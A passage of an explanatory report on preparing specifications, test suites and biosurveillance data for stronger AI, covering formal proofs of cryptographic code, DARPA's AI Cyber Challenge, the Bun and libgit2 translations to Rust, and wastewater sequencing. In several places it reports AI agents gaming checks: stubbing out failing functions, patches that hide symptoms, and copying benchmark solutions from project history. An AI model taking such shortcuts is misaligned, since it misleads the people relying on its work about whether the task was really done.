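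*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, gives a rough measure of the human time involved. Succinct's researchers used AI agents to formalize one of their own papers in Lean. People spent one to two times as long on this as on writing the paper, whereas the company considers ten times as long to be usual. Most of that time went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. For a short theorem, they need to check only a few lines of Lean, but for a full cryptographic protocol they may have to read a thousand.

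As in the 24-month example, the specification takes up most of the remaining time once AI speeds up the proofs. Succinct's figures come from one project by a team that knew its own paper thoroughly. People specifying somebody else's software would probably need longer.

AI could also reduce the work of keeping proofs up to date. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes. If an AI system could do in a day a repair that took the seL4 team a year, programmers could verify software that they revise every week. A specification would then remain useful through many versions of the program, as long as its requirements stayed the same.

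### AI provers on production code

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes what happens when specifications already exist. It covers software that lets one computer run a program and produce a short certificate that the program ran correctly. Other computers can check the certificate without rerunning the program. A mistake in this software could invalidate every certificate. The software is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

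Their pipeline has four stages. A tool first translates the Rust code into Lean, turning loops into recursive functions and making every possible arithmetic overflow an explicit failure. The team then specifies what the code should do, either by hand for simple functions or by importing a definition from ArkLib or CompPoly, two libraries of formal cryptography and algebra built on Mathlib. People and AI provers then write the proofs, with help from Lean's automation. Finally, Lean's checker verifies every proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

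The team applied the pipeline to eight pieces of code. One contains a function that decides how far to shrink a mathematical problem in each round of a protocol. It must never shrink the problem by more than a set maximum or past its final size. In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph proved that the function respects both limits. For the maximum, Aleph broke the problem into small reusable lemmas and found that the proof didn't need one of the team's assumptions. The proof for the final size did need that assumption, to rule out a subtraction with a negative result.

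Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that two theorems are a small sample. In their informal experiments, AI provers handled simple arithmetic and case-by-case reasoning well, but people still had to find loop invariants and decide what to assume about outside components. People also had to guide the proof that one piece of code matched an abstract definition in ArkLib, although the library had saved the team from writing that definition. Klaus and colleagues expect the division of work to shift as provers improve.

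Microsoft has gone further with SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for the library's Rust versions of SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file or message, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way meant to withstand quantum computers. Preview versions of Windows already use this code.

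Microsoft's team writes a Lean specification that follows the published standard as closely as possible, loop by loop, so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. The specification is executable, so the team also runs it on official test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, to catch copying errors and misunderstandings. AI agents help draft the specification, and people review it.

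A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean, and agents write proofs that the code and the specification give the same result for every permitted input. The agents work only on the proofs, so they cannot make the task easier by changing the code that customers will run. When programmers change that code, Microsoft can translate it and check the proofs again. If a proof fails, either it needs an update or the change introduced a mistake.

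Some parts of SymCrypt still depend on human review, including small models of special processor instructions and of code that handles memory directly. Microsoft writes that agents can dramatically speed up work that took specialists months, but gives no measurements. Its results are therefore better evidence that AI can help complete such proofs in a commercial product than of how much labor AI saves.

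Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to test directly how fast AI can help verify software, using about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel's version of WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers. Galois, a research company, plans to use established tools in Rocq, another proof language, while the company Math, Inc. tries the same task in Lean. They hope to cut person-years of work to days or weeks, and promise either a checked proof or a detailed account of where the tools fell short. In late August 2026, the project page still described a plan and reported no result.

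The WireGuard code is a good target because much of the thinking about its specification is already done. WireGuard's *Formal Verification* explains that researchers had proved that the protocol keeps keys secret and has other security properties. Those proofs cover an abstract model of the messages the computers exchange, so an error in the C code could still undo the protection. Galois aims to rule out such errors and also prove that the code makes no memory errors.

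### A £20 million bet on verified defenses

ARIA's call for proposals presents formal proof as a way to change the balance between attackers and defenders. Defenders usually have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. ARIA argues that if a proof confines a program to the behavior its specification allows, attackers have nothing left to find. As a precedent, it cites HACMS, a US military research program in which vehicles with verified software, including a helicopter, withstood teams of expert attackers.

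ARIA restricts this argument to attacks that work purely by sending data to running code. It excludes attacks that trick employees, tamper with suppliers, or exploit badly configured systems or physical signals such as power use. By the estimate it gives, the attacks it includes account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. Even if verification stopped all of them, well over half of the damage would remain.

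The call offered £20 million for several teams that build verified software and one independent team that attacks it. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for studying the results and choosing the next target. The attack week matters because a proof covers only the specification, and an attacker may find something its writers left out. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is now funding eight projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The last project is due to end in November 2027, and the page reports no results yet.

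One of the projects is Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, which Donaldson helps lead. It aims to verify the software that runs large language models for many users at once. A fault in that software could let an attacker shut down a service or expose one customer's data to another. The software is complicated because engineers have optimized it heavily for speed, but its specification is unusually clean. The next word, or piece of a word, depends on the model's weights and the text so far through a well-defined mathematical function. If the team proves that the software computes that function separately for each customer, one customer's text cannot influence another's answer. An eavesdropper might still learn something from how long the answer takes, unless the specification covers timing.

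### Dodds: most software has no specification to write down

Nearly all of these projects deal with cryptography, communication protocols or other components with precise rules. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds of Galois argues that there is a reason for this. He distinguishes difficult work from work that is merely expensive. He thinks humanity could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year if it spent enough money, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler. But he thinks nobody would know where to start with a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

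Dodds identifies five properties of a useful formal specification. People can express it in fairly simple mathematics and reason about it easily. It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it. Designers and users agree that it is correct, and it changes little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels such as seL4 and programs that parse simple formats naturally have specifications like this, which is why they make up most of the success stories.

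Other software usually has too many specifications, and they contradict each other. A company may have a two-slide presentation, a 7,000-page requirements document, user manuals, tests and its programmers' unwritten habits. When Dodds finds a contradiction between a document and the program, the client often replies that it doesn't matter or that the company changed the rule six months ago. When he asks whether the program should permit some unusual behavior, the client may never have considered the question. Vague documents help people work together because they can leave such questions open, but writing a formal specification requires answering them.

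His main evidence is PDF, which is hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained official standard, many programs that read it and an enormous supply of examples. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but for most of them nobody can say whether they are good or bad.

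Galois spent several years trying to formalize PDF in a US defense research project called SafeDocs. It worked closely with the PDF Association and built a new language for the purpose. Dodds admits that the specification neither describes what real PDF readers do nor defines what they should do. More time might not have helped, because the people who make and use PDFs did not agree on what the specification should say.

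Dodds expects the same difficulty once AI makes proofs easy to produce. He predicts that people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," he writes. He also doesn't think engineers should start every new system from a formal specification, because in most cases the benefits would not be worth it.

His argument is convincing for PDF, but a muddled standard can sometimes be fixed. Donaldson and his colleagues at Imperial worked with Google engineers on SPIR-V, a language that graphics programs use to give instructions to graphics chips. Its rules about the order in which instructions run were ambiguous and in places contradicted what their designers intended. The team built a small formal model and compared it with the written standard, existing tests, a checking tool and the designers' judgment. Each disagreement exposed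 a mistake in at least one of them. The team eventually found a much simpler way to state the rules, which was added to the official standard.

SPIR-V's designers were available to settle disputes and could change the standard. PDF has an official body too, but it cannot fix the faulty documents people already have or make all PDF software reject them. An AI system could list a thousand ambiguities in an afternoon, but the people responsible might still need a year to agree on how to resolve them. Before starting on a specification, people should therefore find out who can decide disputed cases and whether others will follow the decision.

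Defenders can also benefit a lot from a specification that covers only part of what a program does. Memory safety, for example, requires only that a program never read or write memory it should not touch. Two PDF readers can display the same faulty document differently and both be memory safe. Rust's compiler already enforces this property in code that uses only the language's safe features, so programmers benefit without writing a specification themselves. Dodds also counts tests as partial specifications, each limited to a single input or scenario. He hopes that better tools will eventually make specification as accessible as programming.

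### What the proofs in libcrux left uncovered

Libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen writes in Rust, shows how much can go wrong around a proof. Cryspen has verified many of the library's core parts. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) say their development method helped them find a timing flaw in other implementations of the algorithm.

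In November 2025, however, a cryptographer reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting data on two kinds of computer. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the fault to unverified substitute code for processors that lack a particular instruction. The company then found more mistakes in libcrux and in a related library, hpke-rs. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then began to reuse nonces, which are numbers that must never repeat with the same key, and an attacker could recover some of the encrypted text.

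In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen flaws in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One caused real decryption failures in part of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which has been in a bitter dispute with Cryspen and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. His broader conclusions therefore deserve some caution, but many of the flaws are specific enough for others to check.

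Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody should expect verified software to be free of bugs. He acknowledges two of the mistakes, one of them his own, and says that both were in unverified code. He reports a similar pattern in HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its verified source generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, which rely on another 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, developers found errors in its specifications twice, while users more often found errors in the unverified part. Bhargavan thinks verification should help in this way, by letting reviewers concentrate on much less code.

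Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software answered the same day with three errors in its specifications and proofs. As Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains, one was in the specification of ML-KEM, which compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number *x*, a program should compute

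3329·*x* / 2^*d*

and round to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half of the divisor, 2^(*d*−1), before dividing and rounding down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and is correct only for compression. With *d* = 1, it expanded 0 to 832 when the answer should be 0. Symbolic Software says that the results were wrong for every input at all five values of *d* that it lists. That is an overstatement, since for *d* = 11 the two formulas agree on about two-thirds of inputs, including 0. At the other four values they never agree.

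The Rust code used the correct formula, so this error did not give users wrong results. It would be much more dangerous in a workflow where AI writes the program from the specification. The AI could write a program that expanded 0 to 832 and prove that it met the specification, and the checker would accept the proof. If asked to make the existing program provable, the AI might replace the correct formula with the wrong one. Running the specification on a single known value, as Microsoft does with its official test vectors, would have exposed the mistake.

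Another error was a proof's false statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into one bit. No valid proof of this exists, but Symbolic Software found that the project's default settings made the checker accept slow parts of the code without checking them. The project's documentation still listed the part containing this statement as fully verified. The unreliable-AI argument depends on the checker running on everything, which did not happen here.

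Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon Web Services' verified cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure in both, but the developers differed greatly in how well they documented what they had proved and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. Any organization can start documenting its proofs well and running them automatically before stronger AI arrives, and both practices will become more important once AI produces more proofs than people can read.

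### Which specifications to write first

The obvious components to start with are those that many systems rely on and whose correct behavior people already agree on, such as cryptography, secure connections, compilers and the kernels that keep programs apart. Dodds points out that almost none of the ones in use today are verified, even though they are critical to security. But where a good standard exists, stronger AI may need little help to turn it into Lean, since Microsoft's agents already help with that. People can save more time in advance by resolving ambiguities in the standard, collecting test vectors and deciding who will review the result.

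Definitions that many proofs can share are also worth writing early. ARIA notes that the behavior of a processor's instructions is usually described only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, and that ambiguities come to light when two chips behave differently. A formal model of those instructions would help with every later proof about machine code for that processor. To resolve the ambiguities, the chip's makers may have to say what they intended or test the hardware to find out what it does, and AI cannot easily shorten the time either takes.

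For browsers, document readers and other untidy software, people should begin with short properties that would stop serious attacks. They might require that a program never touch memory outside its own area, use a nonce twice with the same key, or let one customer's data reach another. These properties are quick to understand and remain valid when programmers add features. An attempt to prove that hpke-rs obeyed the nonce rule would have exposed the problem with its 32-bit counter.

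These properties should cover the functions that other programs call, including the wrappers around a verified core, because many of the failures in libcrux and hpke-rs occurred there. A complete specification of a browser can wait, because a team could spend years on it and find, as the SafeDocs team did, that the people who build and use the software still disagree about what it should do.

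## What do test suites and test harnesses add?

An AI system can check its work against a good test suite even without a formal specification. Tests give weaker assurance than a proof, but in 2025 and 2026 developers relied on them when using AI to find and repair flaws and to translate half a million lines of code into another language.

### Test harnesses and the oracle problem

People normally open pictures in a photo app using buttons and menus. To test the app's picture decoder, a programmer can write a harness that takes any string of bytes, passes it straight to the decoder and records what happens. A computer can then try thousands of inputs without anyone opening them by hand.

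Testing also requires a way to decide whether each result is right. Computer scientists call this the test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. An oracle for crashes takes almost no work, because no picture should ever crash the decoder. Programmers can extend it by adding sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when, for example, it misuses memory. But a decoder that turns every red pixel green doesn't crash, and to catch that error the tester needs to know what the picture should look like.

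Donaldson ran into this problem when he tested compilers for graphics chips. The rules for graphics programs don't fully specify rounding, so two chips can draw slightly different images and both be correct. He and his colleagues changed a program in ways that should not affect its image, then ran the original and the changed version on the same chip. If the images differed a lot, the compiler had a bug, even though nobody knew exactly what the correct image was. This method, called metamorphic testing, exposed bugs in every combination of chip and driver they tried. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone.

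A similar rule works for databases. The rows with a price above 5, the rows with a price of 5 or less, and the rows with no price should together make up the whole table. A tester can check this on any table without knowing what it contains. Donaldson considers such rules partial specifications. They are attractive as groundwork because a person only has to think of each rule once, and a later AI can use it to check any number of inputs.

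### Fuzzing and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid files, changes them at random, and keeps any changed file that makes the program run code it had not run before. It then changes those files again, gradually reaching deeper parts of the program.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the final, which ended in August 2025. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in these programs.

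The organizers had also prepared the environments. Setting up each program for the semifinal had taken them a lot of engineering. For the final, they switched to OSS-Fuzz, an existing project that supplies build tools and fuzzing harnesses for open-source software. The scored tasks drew on 24 programs with a total of 301 harnesses, and the organizers did not score five tasks that had no harness. The finalists therefore never had to write a harness or work out how to build an unfamiliar program. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding both challenges to future contests.

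DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this average covers successful submissions of every kind, including inputs that trigger a crash and correct verdicts on bug reports, so it is not the cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That overstates the cost of a patch, because the money also paid for the systems' other work and several teams often fixed the same flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of preparing the harnesses.

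Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this an ordinary fuzzer could have done by running one without AI for up to six hours on the harnesses that led to planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs). The contest systems found 22 that it missed, for which Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models. Some flaws appeared only when the program opened a PDF containing a particular kind of form, or data compressed in a certain way. A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce such a file, but a language model can read the program's code and write a short script that builds one. The harnesses were already useful without AI, and AI made them more useful, so they are a complement to it.

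The contest systems also missed flaws that the ordinary fuzzer found, often for mundane reasons. Wireshark's build produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, enough to exhaust a machine's disk or memory. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once missed it. Another required a different sanitizer, which only one team used successfully. People who knew these programs could have written these details down in advance.

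The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 such flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, the firm Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues from the contest so that maintainers would receive only proven bugs.

### Checking that a patch works

A patch should remove the flaw and leave everything else as it was. An automatic check usually builds the patched program, runs it on the input that caused the crash, and then runs the project's existing tests. In the final, the organizers tried each patch on their own crash inputs and on those found by all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only the one input its author had seen would probably fail.

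Even so, many bad patches can pass. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents a crash input for each planted flaw. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of them (38%). Patches from the other agent, which specialized in security, passed every check for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected those for 26 (46%).

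Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom. For instance, an agent might stop an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colors along edges, and another removed a line that released memory, which created a memory leak. Stronger models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the same tests will still miss the ones that remain.

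Running the two agents cost $341 in model fees, and reviewing their patches took two person-weeks. If the image library's tests had compared a few decoded pictures with correct versions, they might have caught the color error before it reached a reviewer. Better tests therefore become more valuable as AI makes patches cheaper to produce.

### Translation from C to Rust

Much critical software is written in C, which lacks Rust's protection against memory errors, but translating old programs by hand is too slow. DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate the work. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, by Barrett-Wilt, describes a university team that has $5 million from the program and wants to prove formally that its translations preserve the original behavior. Intel's team uses tests to check this instead.

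Translation makes the oracle problem much easier, because the original program can supply the expected outputs. In equivalence testing, a tester runs both versions on the same input and compares the results. This method cannot show whether the original was right, so a faithful translation may carry over old mistakes.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool IDEAS, which uses a language model to translate C into Rust one function or data structure at a time, or a small group if they depend on each other. The tool wraps the new Rust code so that C code can call it, swaps it in for the original, and runs the tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, the tool translates that piece again before any other code depends on the mistake.

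Arvinte and Cornelius tried IDEAS on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, for which experts had written equivalence tests. With GPT-5.4, 63 translations passed all their tests when the tool had no test feedback, and 70 did when it had feedback. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number rose from 73 to 75. Some projects had only one test, and Arvinte and Cornelius do not describe a separate set for scoring, so part of the gain may come from translations that fit those particular tests.

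They also translated a much larger program, a command-line tool built on the libgit2 library, deliberately without using its tests. The 112,000 lines of C became 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and used only the language's safe features. The help command worked, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. The AI had left several file operations as stubs, placeholders that compile but don't perform the operation. Repairs took only eight hours of human time and $6.50 of AI use. The official benchmark script then ran without crashing, but that is little evidence that untested commands work.

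AI can write some of the missing tests. Claude Mythos Preview wrote equivalence tests for 68 of the small libraries, at a median cost of about $4 each. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. IDEAS did no worse with these tests than with the experts' tests. The C code provided the right answers, so the model did not have to work them out. These libraries were all 3,500 lines or shorter, and Arvinte and Cornelius expect a program with millions of lines to need a more careful approach.

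### What the test suite did for Bun

Bun is a program for running JavaScript and building applications with it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes how he used AI agents in May 2026 to translate it into Rust from 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he has an interest in the story, but some of it is easy to check. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

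Bun's developers wrote its tests in TypeScript, an extended form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have introduced the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests.

Agents wrote the first draft without using the suite. They translated 1,448 files according to a guide that Sumner had prepared with AI, while other agents reviewed their work, and "absolutely none of it worked yet". The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. Once the program could run, they worked through the failing tests. For each failure, one agent proposed a fix, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the result. In two days, the number of failing test files on Bun's test servers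 fell from 972 to 23. Sumner's team did not skip or delete any tests. He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running.

Nobody tried the same port without the tests, so their exact contribution is unknown. The closest comparison is the libgit2 translation, although it used an older model and a different method. That large translation also compiled, but it crashed on basic commands until someone ran them and had the errors fixed. The tests probably made a similar difference for Bun, and they were Sumner's main reason to trust a million lines that no person could read in 11 days.

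The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so a feature that updates web pages during development broke for users but worked in the developers' debug builds. In another, a temporary value of 64 remained where the old code used 2,048. This lowered a limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Since the port, fuzzers have run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 further fixes.

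The Ladybird browser's developers took a more gradual approach to their AI-assisted move to Rust, starting with parts of the JavaScript engine that were fairly self-contained and already had extensive tests (Willison, 2026).

### What poor tests do

SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI fixes real problems from open-source projects, using tests to judge each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only suspicious cases, but 82 problems are still about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken.

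Both benchmarks take their tasks from real projects, where programmers often write a test with one particular fix in mind. Such a test might require an exact error message that the problem description never mentions. The programmer who chose the message would not notice, but an AI system would fail if its equally good solution worded the message differently. A maintainer who plans to let AI rely on existing tests should therefore check whether those tests accept other correct solutions.

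Tests that are too loose cause the opposite problem. If the only test for a postage calculator expects $9 for a two-kilogram parcel, a program that always returns $9 passes. Real AI systems find similar shortcuts. When Sumner wanted all of Bun's code to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro from the projects' recorded history. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model that writes both the code and its tests may write tests that always pass.

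Hidden tests make shortcuts harder. If the AI cannot see that the next parcel weighs ten kilograms, it cannot prepare a separate answer for that weight. The pooled crash inputs in DARPA's contest worked as hidden tests because each team had seen only some of them. Hidden tests lose their value if the AI can find them on the same computer or submit enough attempts to work out the expected answers from the results.

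An independent oracle, such as the original C program or a rule about database rows, helps against honest mistakes as well. An AI that misunderstands the postage rules will probably write the same misunderstanding into its own tests, but the post office's existing calculator will give different answers. Simple mechanical limits also help. IDEAS, for example, rejects any wrapper if the AI has changed even one character of the interface that C programs use to call it.

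People are still needed to catch faults that no test covers. Because reviewers are scarce, maintainers should run every automatic check first. They can also have a second AI look for faults, as Sumner did. He told his reviewing agents to assume the code was wrong and showed them none of the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They caught real memory errors in code that compiled.

### Attackers can use harnesses too

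A harness that helps a defender find a flaw will help an attacker find it just as well, and harnesses for open-source programs are usually public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that the contest systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can patch a flaw before criminals exploit it.

That reply holds only if repairs keep up with discoveries. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the contest systems patched fewer than half of the real flaws they found, and an attacker doesn't need a patch. Later figures look somewhat better. In FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, one of the finalist teams claims 62 further discoveries in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Defenders can also get ahead of attackers by running a harness on new code before they release it. They have no such advantage with flaws in software that people already use,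 particularly where users are slow to update.

Tests of ordinary behavior, such as whether a decoder shows the right colors, are less risky than some other tests because they give attackers little help in finding flaws. They also make it much easier to accept a good patch. A project that has harnesses but few such tests should probably write the tests first, so that it can repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them.

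### What a maintainer could prepare now

Maintainers could start with a build that produces the same working program on any computer with one command. Team Atlanta's system, which won DARPA's contest, allowed 30 minutes for each patch. In one case, building Wireshark took most of that time, so the system never finished a repair that one of its agents could make under laboratory conditions. Maintainers could also store the parts of the build that rarely change, and record how much memory it needs and which sanitizers work with it.

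Maintainers could also save real inputs, especially unusual ones. Five of the seven finalist teams gathered sample files before the contest to give their fuzzers a good start, and Zhang and colleagues partly blame poor starting files for the ordinary fuzzer's weak results on Java. A later AI will be able to invent unusual files, but it won't have the ones customers sent in 2026 unless someone kept them. Maintainers would have to remove private information and ask permission where necessary.

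Old bug reports are a source of regression tests, which check that a past flaw has not returned. Google used this method after buying Donaldson's testing company in 2018. Whenever fuzzing exposed a bug in a graphics driver that had passed the industry's official tests, Google used its tools to reduce the program that triggered the bug to a short example, then added that example to the official tests. Other manufacturers' drivers then had to pass it too. A maintainer can check each new regression test by confirming that it fails on the old version of the software and passes on the repaired one. Because the test may contain the input an attacker needs, publishing it is safer after most users have updated.

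Where possible, these tests should use the program from the outside, as Bun's do, so that they still work if AI later rewrites it in another language. Maintainers should also run them on the version that users will install. Testing Bun's page-updating feature on a release build could have caught the error, which did not appear in debug builds.

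## What must a biosurveillance pipeline collect before better AI can use it?

Biosurveillance is the routine collection and analysis of samples and health data to detect outbreaks early. Later AI systems can't analyze samples that nobody took, so a pipeline should collect genetic material from the same places, by the same methods, for years. It should also keep the complete results, some of the leftover material, and a record of where each sample came from and how the laboratory handled it.

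Most programs today use PCR, a test that is cheap, fast and sensitive but detects only stretches of genetic material chosen in advance. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of a new lineage of mpox, clade Ib, which may have circulated unnoticed since 2011. An outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the lineage in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared that August.

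Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so nobody has to choose in advance which organism to look for. This makes its results more useful to a later AI than PCR results, which cover only the pathogens people thought to test for at the time. The AI could search archived sequences for a virus that was unknown when the samples were collected.

### One sample's route through the pipeline

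At a treatment plant that serves a million people, an automatic sampler can draw a little sewage at intervals for 24 hours, and a worker then sends a bottle of the mixture to a laboratory. Everyone connected to the sewers contributes, including people who never see a doctor. But the plant's operator has to agree, and someone has to collect and ship the sample every week. AI could help choose which plants to sample, but it can do little about these requirements.

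A pipeline can also collect samples from travelers and patients. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) describes American programs that use nasal swabs from arriving passengers, wastewater from airplanes and hospitals, and blood-bank specimens. A swab contains much less unrelated material than sewage, and doctors may be able to link a swab taken in a clinic to the patient's outcome. But swabbing requires willing participants and usually an ethics board's approval.

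At the laboratory, technicians concentrate the viruses and extract their DNA and RNA, the molecules that carry genetic information. Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other organisms, and removing some of it first costs extra. AI can suggest better methods, but somebody has to try them on real sewage. *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* describes a trial in which researchers released a known quantity of a harmless stand-in bacterium into a sewer and looked for it in samples. They found it on both days they tried, a week apart, but the method was three to four times as sensitive on the second day. Researchers need many such trials to learn how reliable a method is, and each requires physical work.

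A sequencing machine then reads the material in short fragments, called reads, often from both ends, which gives a read pair. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) puts the cost at about $3 per billion bases on Illumina machines and about $300 on Oxford Nanopore machines. The group, now called SecureBio Detection, is the surveillance arm of the nonprofit SecureBio. It prefers Illumina for wastewater, where viruses are so rare that a laboratory needs an enormous number of reads. Nanopore machines suit swabs because they can give results within a day. AI cannot make either machine run much faster, and money often limits sequencing more than machine speed does. SecureBio can process more than 80 samples a week but has processed far fewer because of the price of supplies.

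Software next removes duplicate reads, because technicians copy a sample's fragments many times while preparing it, and counting the copies would make a rare virus look common. Software also removes reads from human DNA to protect privacy. Ordinary programs already do both. Lawyers, ethics boards and the public should decide how thoroughly to remove human material.

The software then compares the remaining reads with databases of known genomes, which can sometimes identify a virus down to the strain. SecureBio (2026) found mumps virus near an international airport in November 2025 that exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, probably from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in. But many wastewater reads match nothing in the databases, and better AI should help a lot with these. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes an AI model with 7 billion parameters, trained on more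 than 1.5 trillion base pairs from wastewater in roughly the way that language models learn from text. The model achieved the best results to date on several benchmarks, including some for recognizing human pathogens, but it is still unclear whether such a model would catch an outbreak sooner.

Analysts can look for an unfamiliar threat by searching for signs of engineering. A read might match a known virus along half its length and something unrelated along the other half, which suggests that someone joined the two. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that this method, called chimera detection, once picked up a harmless engineered cytomegalovirus that came from vaccine development near a sampling site. Analysts can also look for sequences that grow steadily more common from week to week, even ones they cannot identify.

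As SecureBio sequenced more, it risked producing more of these flags than its reviewers could handle. It now gives each flagged read to general-purpose AI models, along with a scoring guide and access to a standard search tool for genetic sequences. The models settle the clear cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. SecureBio does not report how often the models wrongly dismiss a flag. It could measure this by hiding known threats among the reads, but people would have to prepare those test cases carefully.

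Somebody must then confirm an alarming result. In 2025, a contractor found what looked like pieces of the COVID-19 virus joined to synthetic material in American wastewater and could not rule out something malicious. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), experts needed several days to establish that the material had contaminated the sample during sequencing. AI might have suspected contamination within minutes, but to confirm this a laboratory would normally sequence a second portion of the same sample, which it can do only if it kept one.

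### How many reads does it take?

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with local infection rates to estimate the cost of detection. Their central quantity, *R*, is the share of all reads that come from a virus in a week when 1% of the population becomes infected. They assume that the virus's share of reads is proportional to new infections, so it would be *R*/10 in a week when 0.1% became infected.

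Suppose a laboratory sequences *n* reads every week. By the time *C* percent of people have caught the virus, the laboratory will have seen about *n* × *R* × *C* reads from it. How fast the virus spreads does not affect this total, because each infection adds the same expected number of reads whenever it happens. If analysts need *T* reads to notice the virus, the laboratory must sequence

*n* = *T* / (*R* × *C*)

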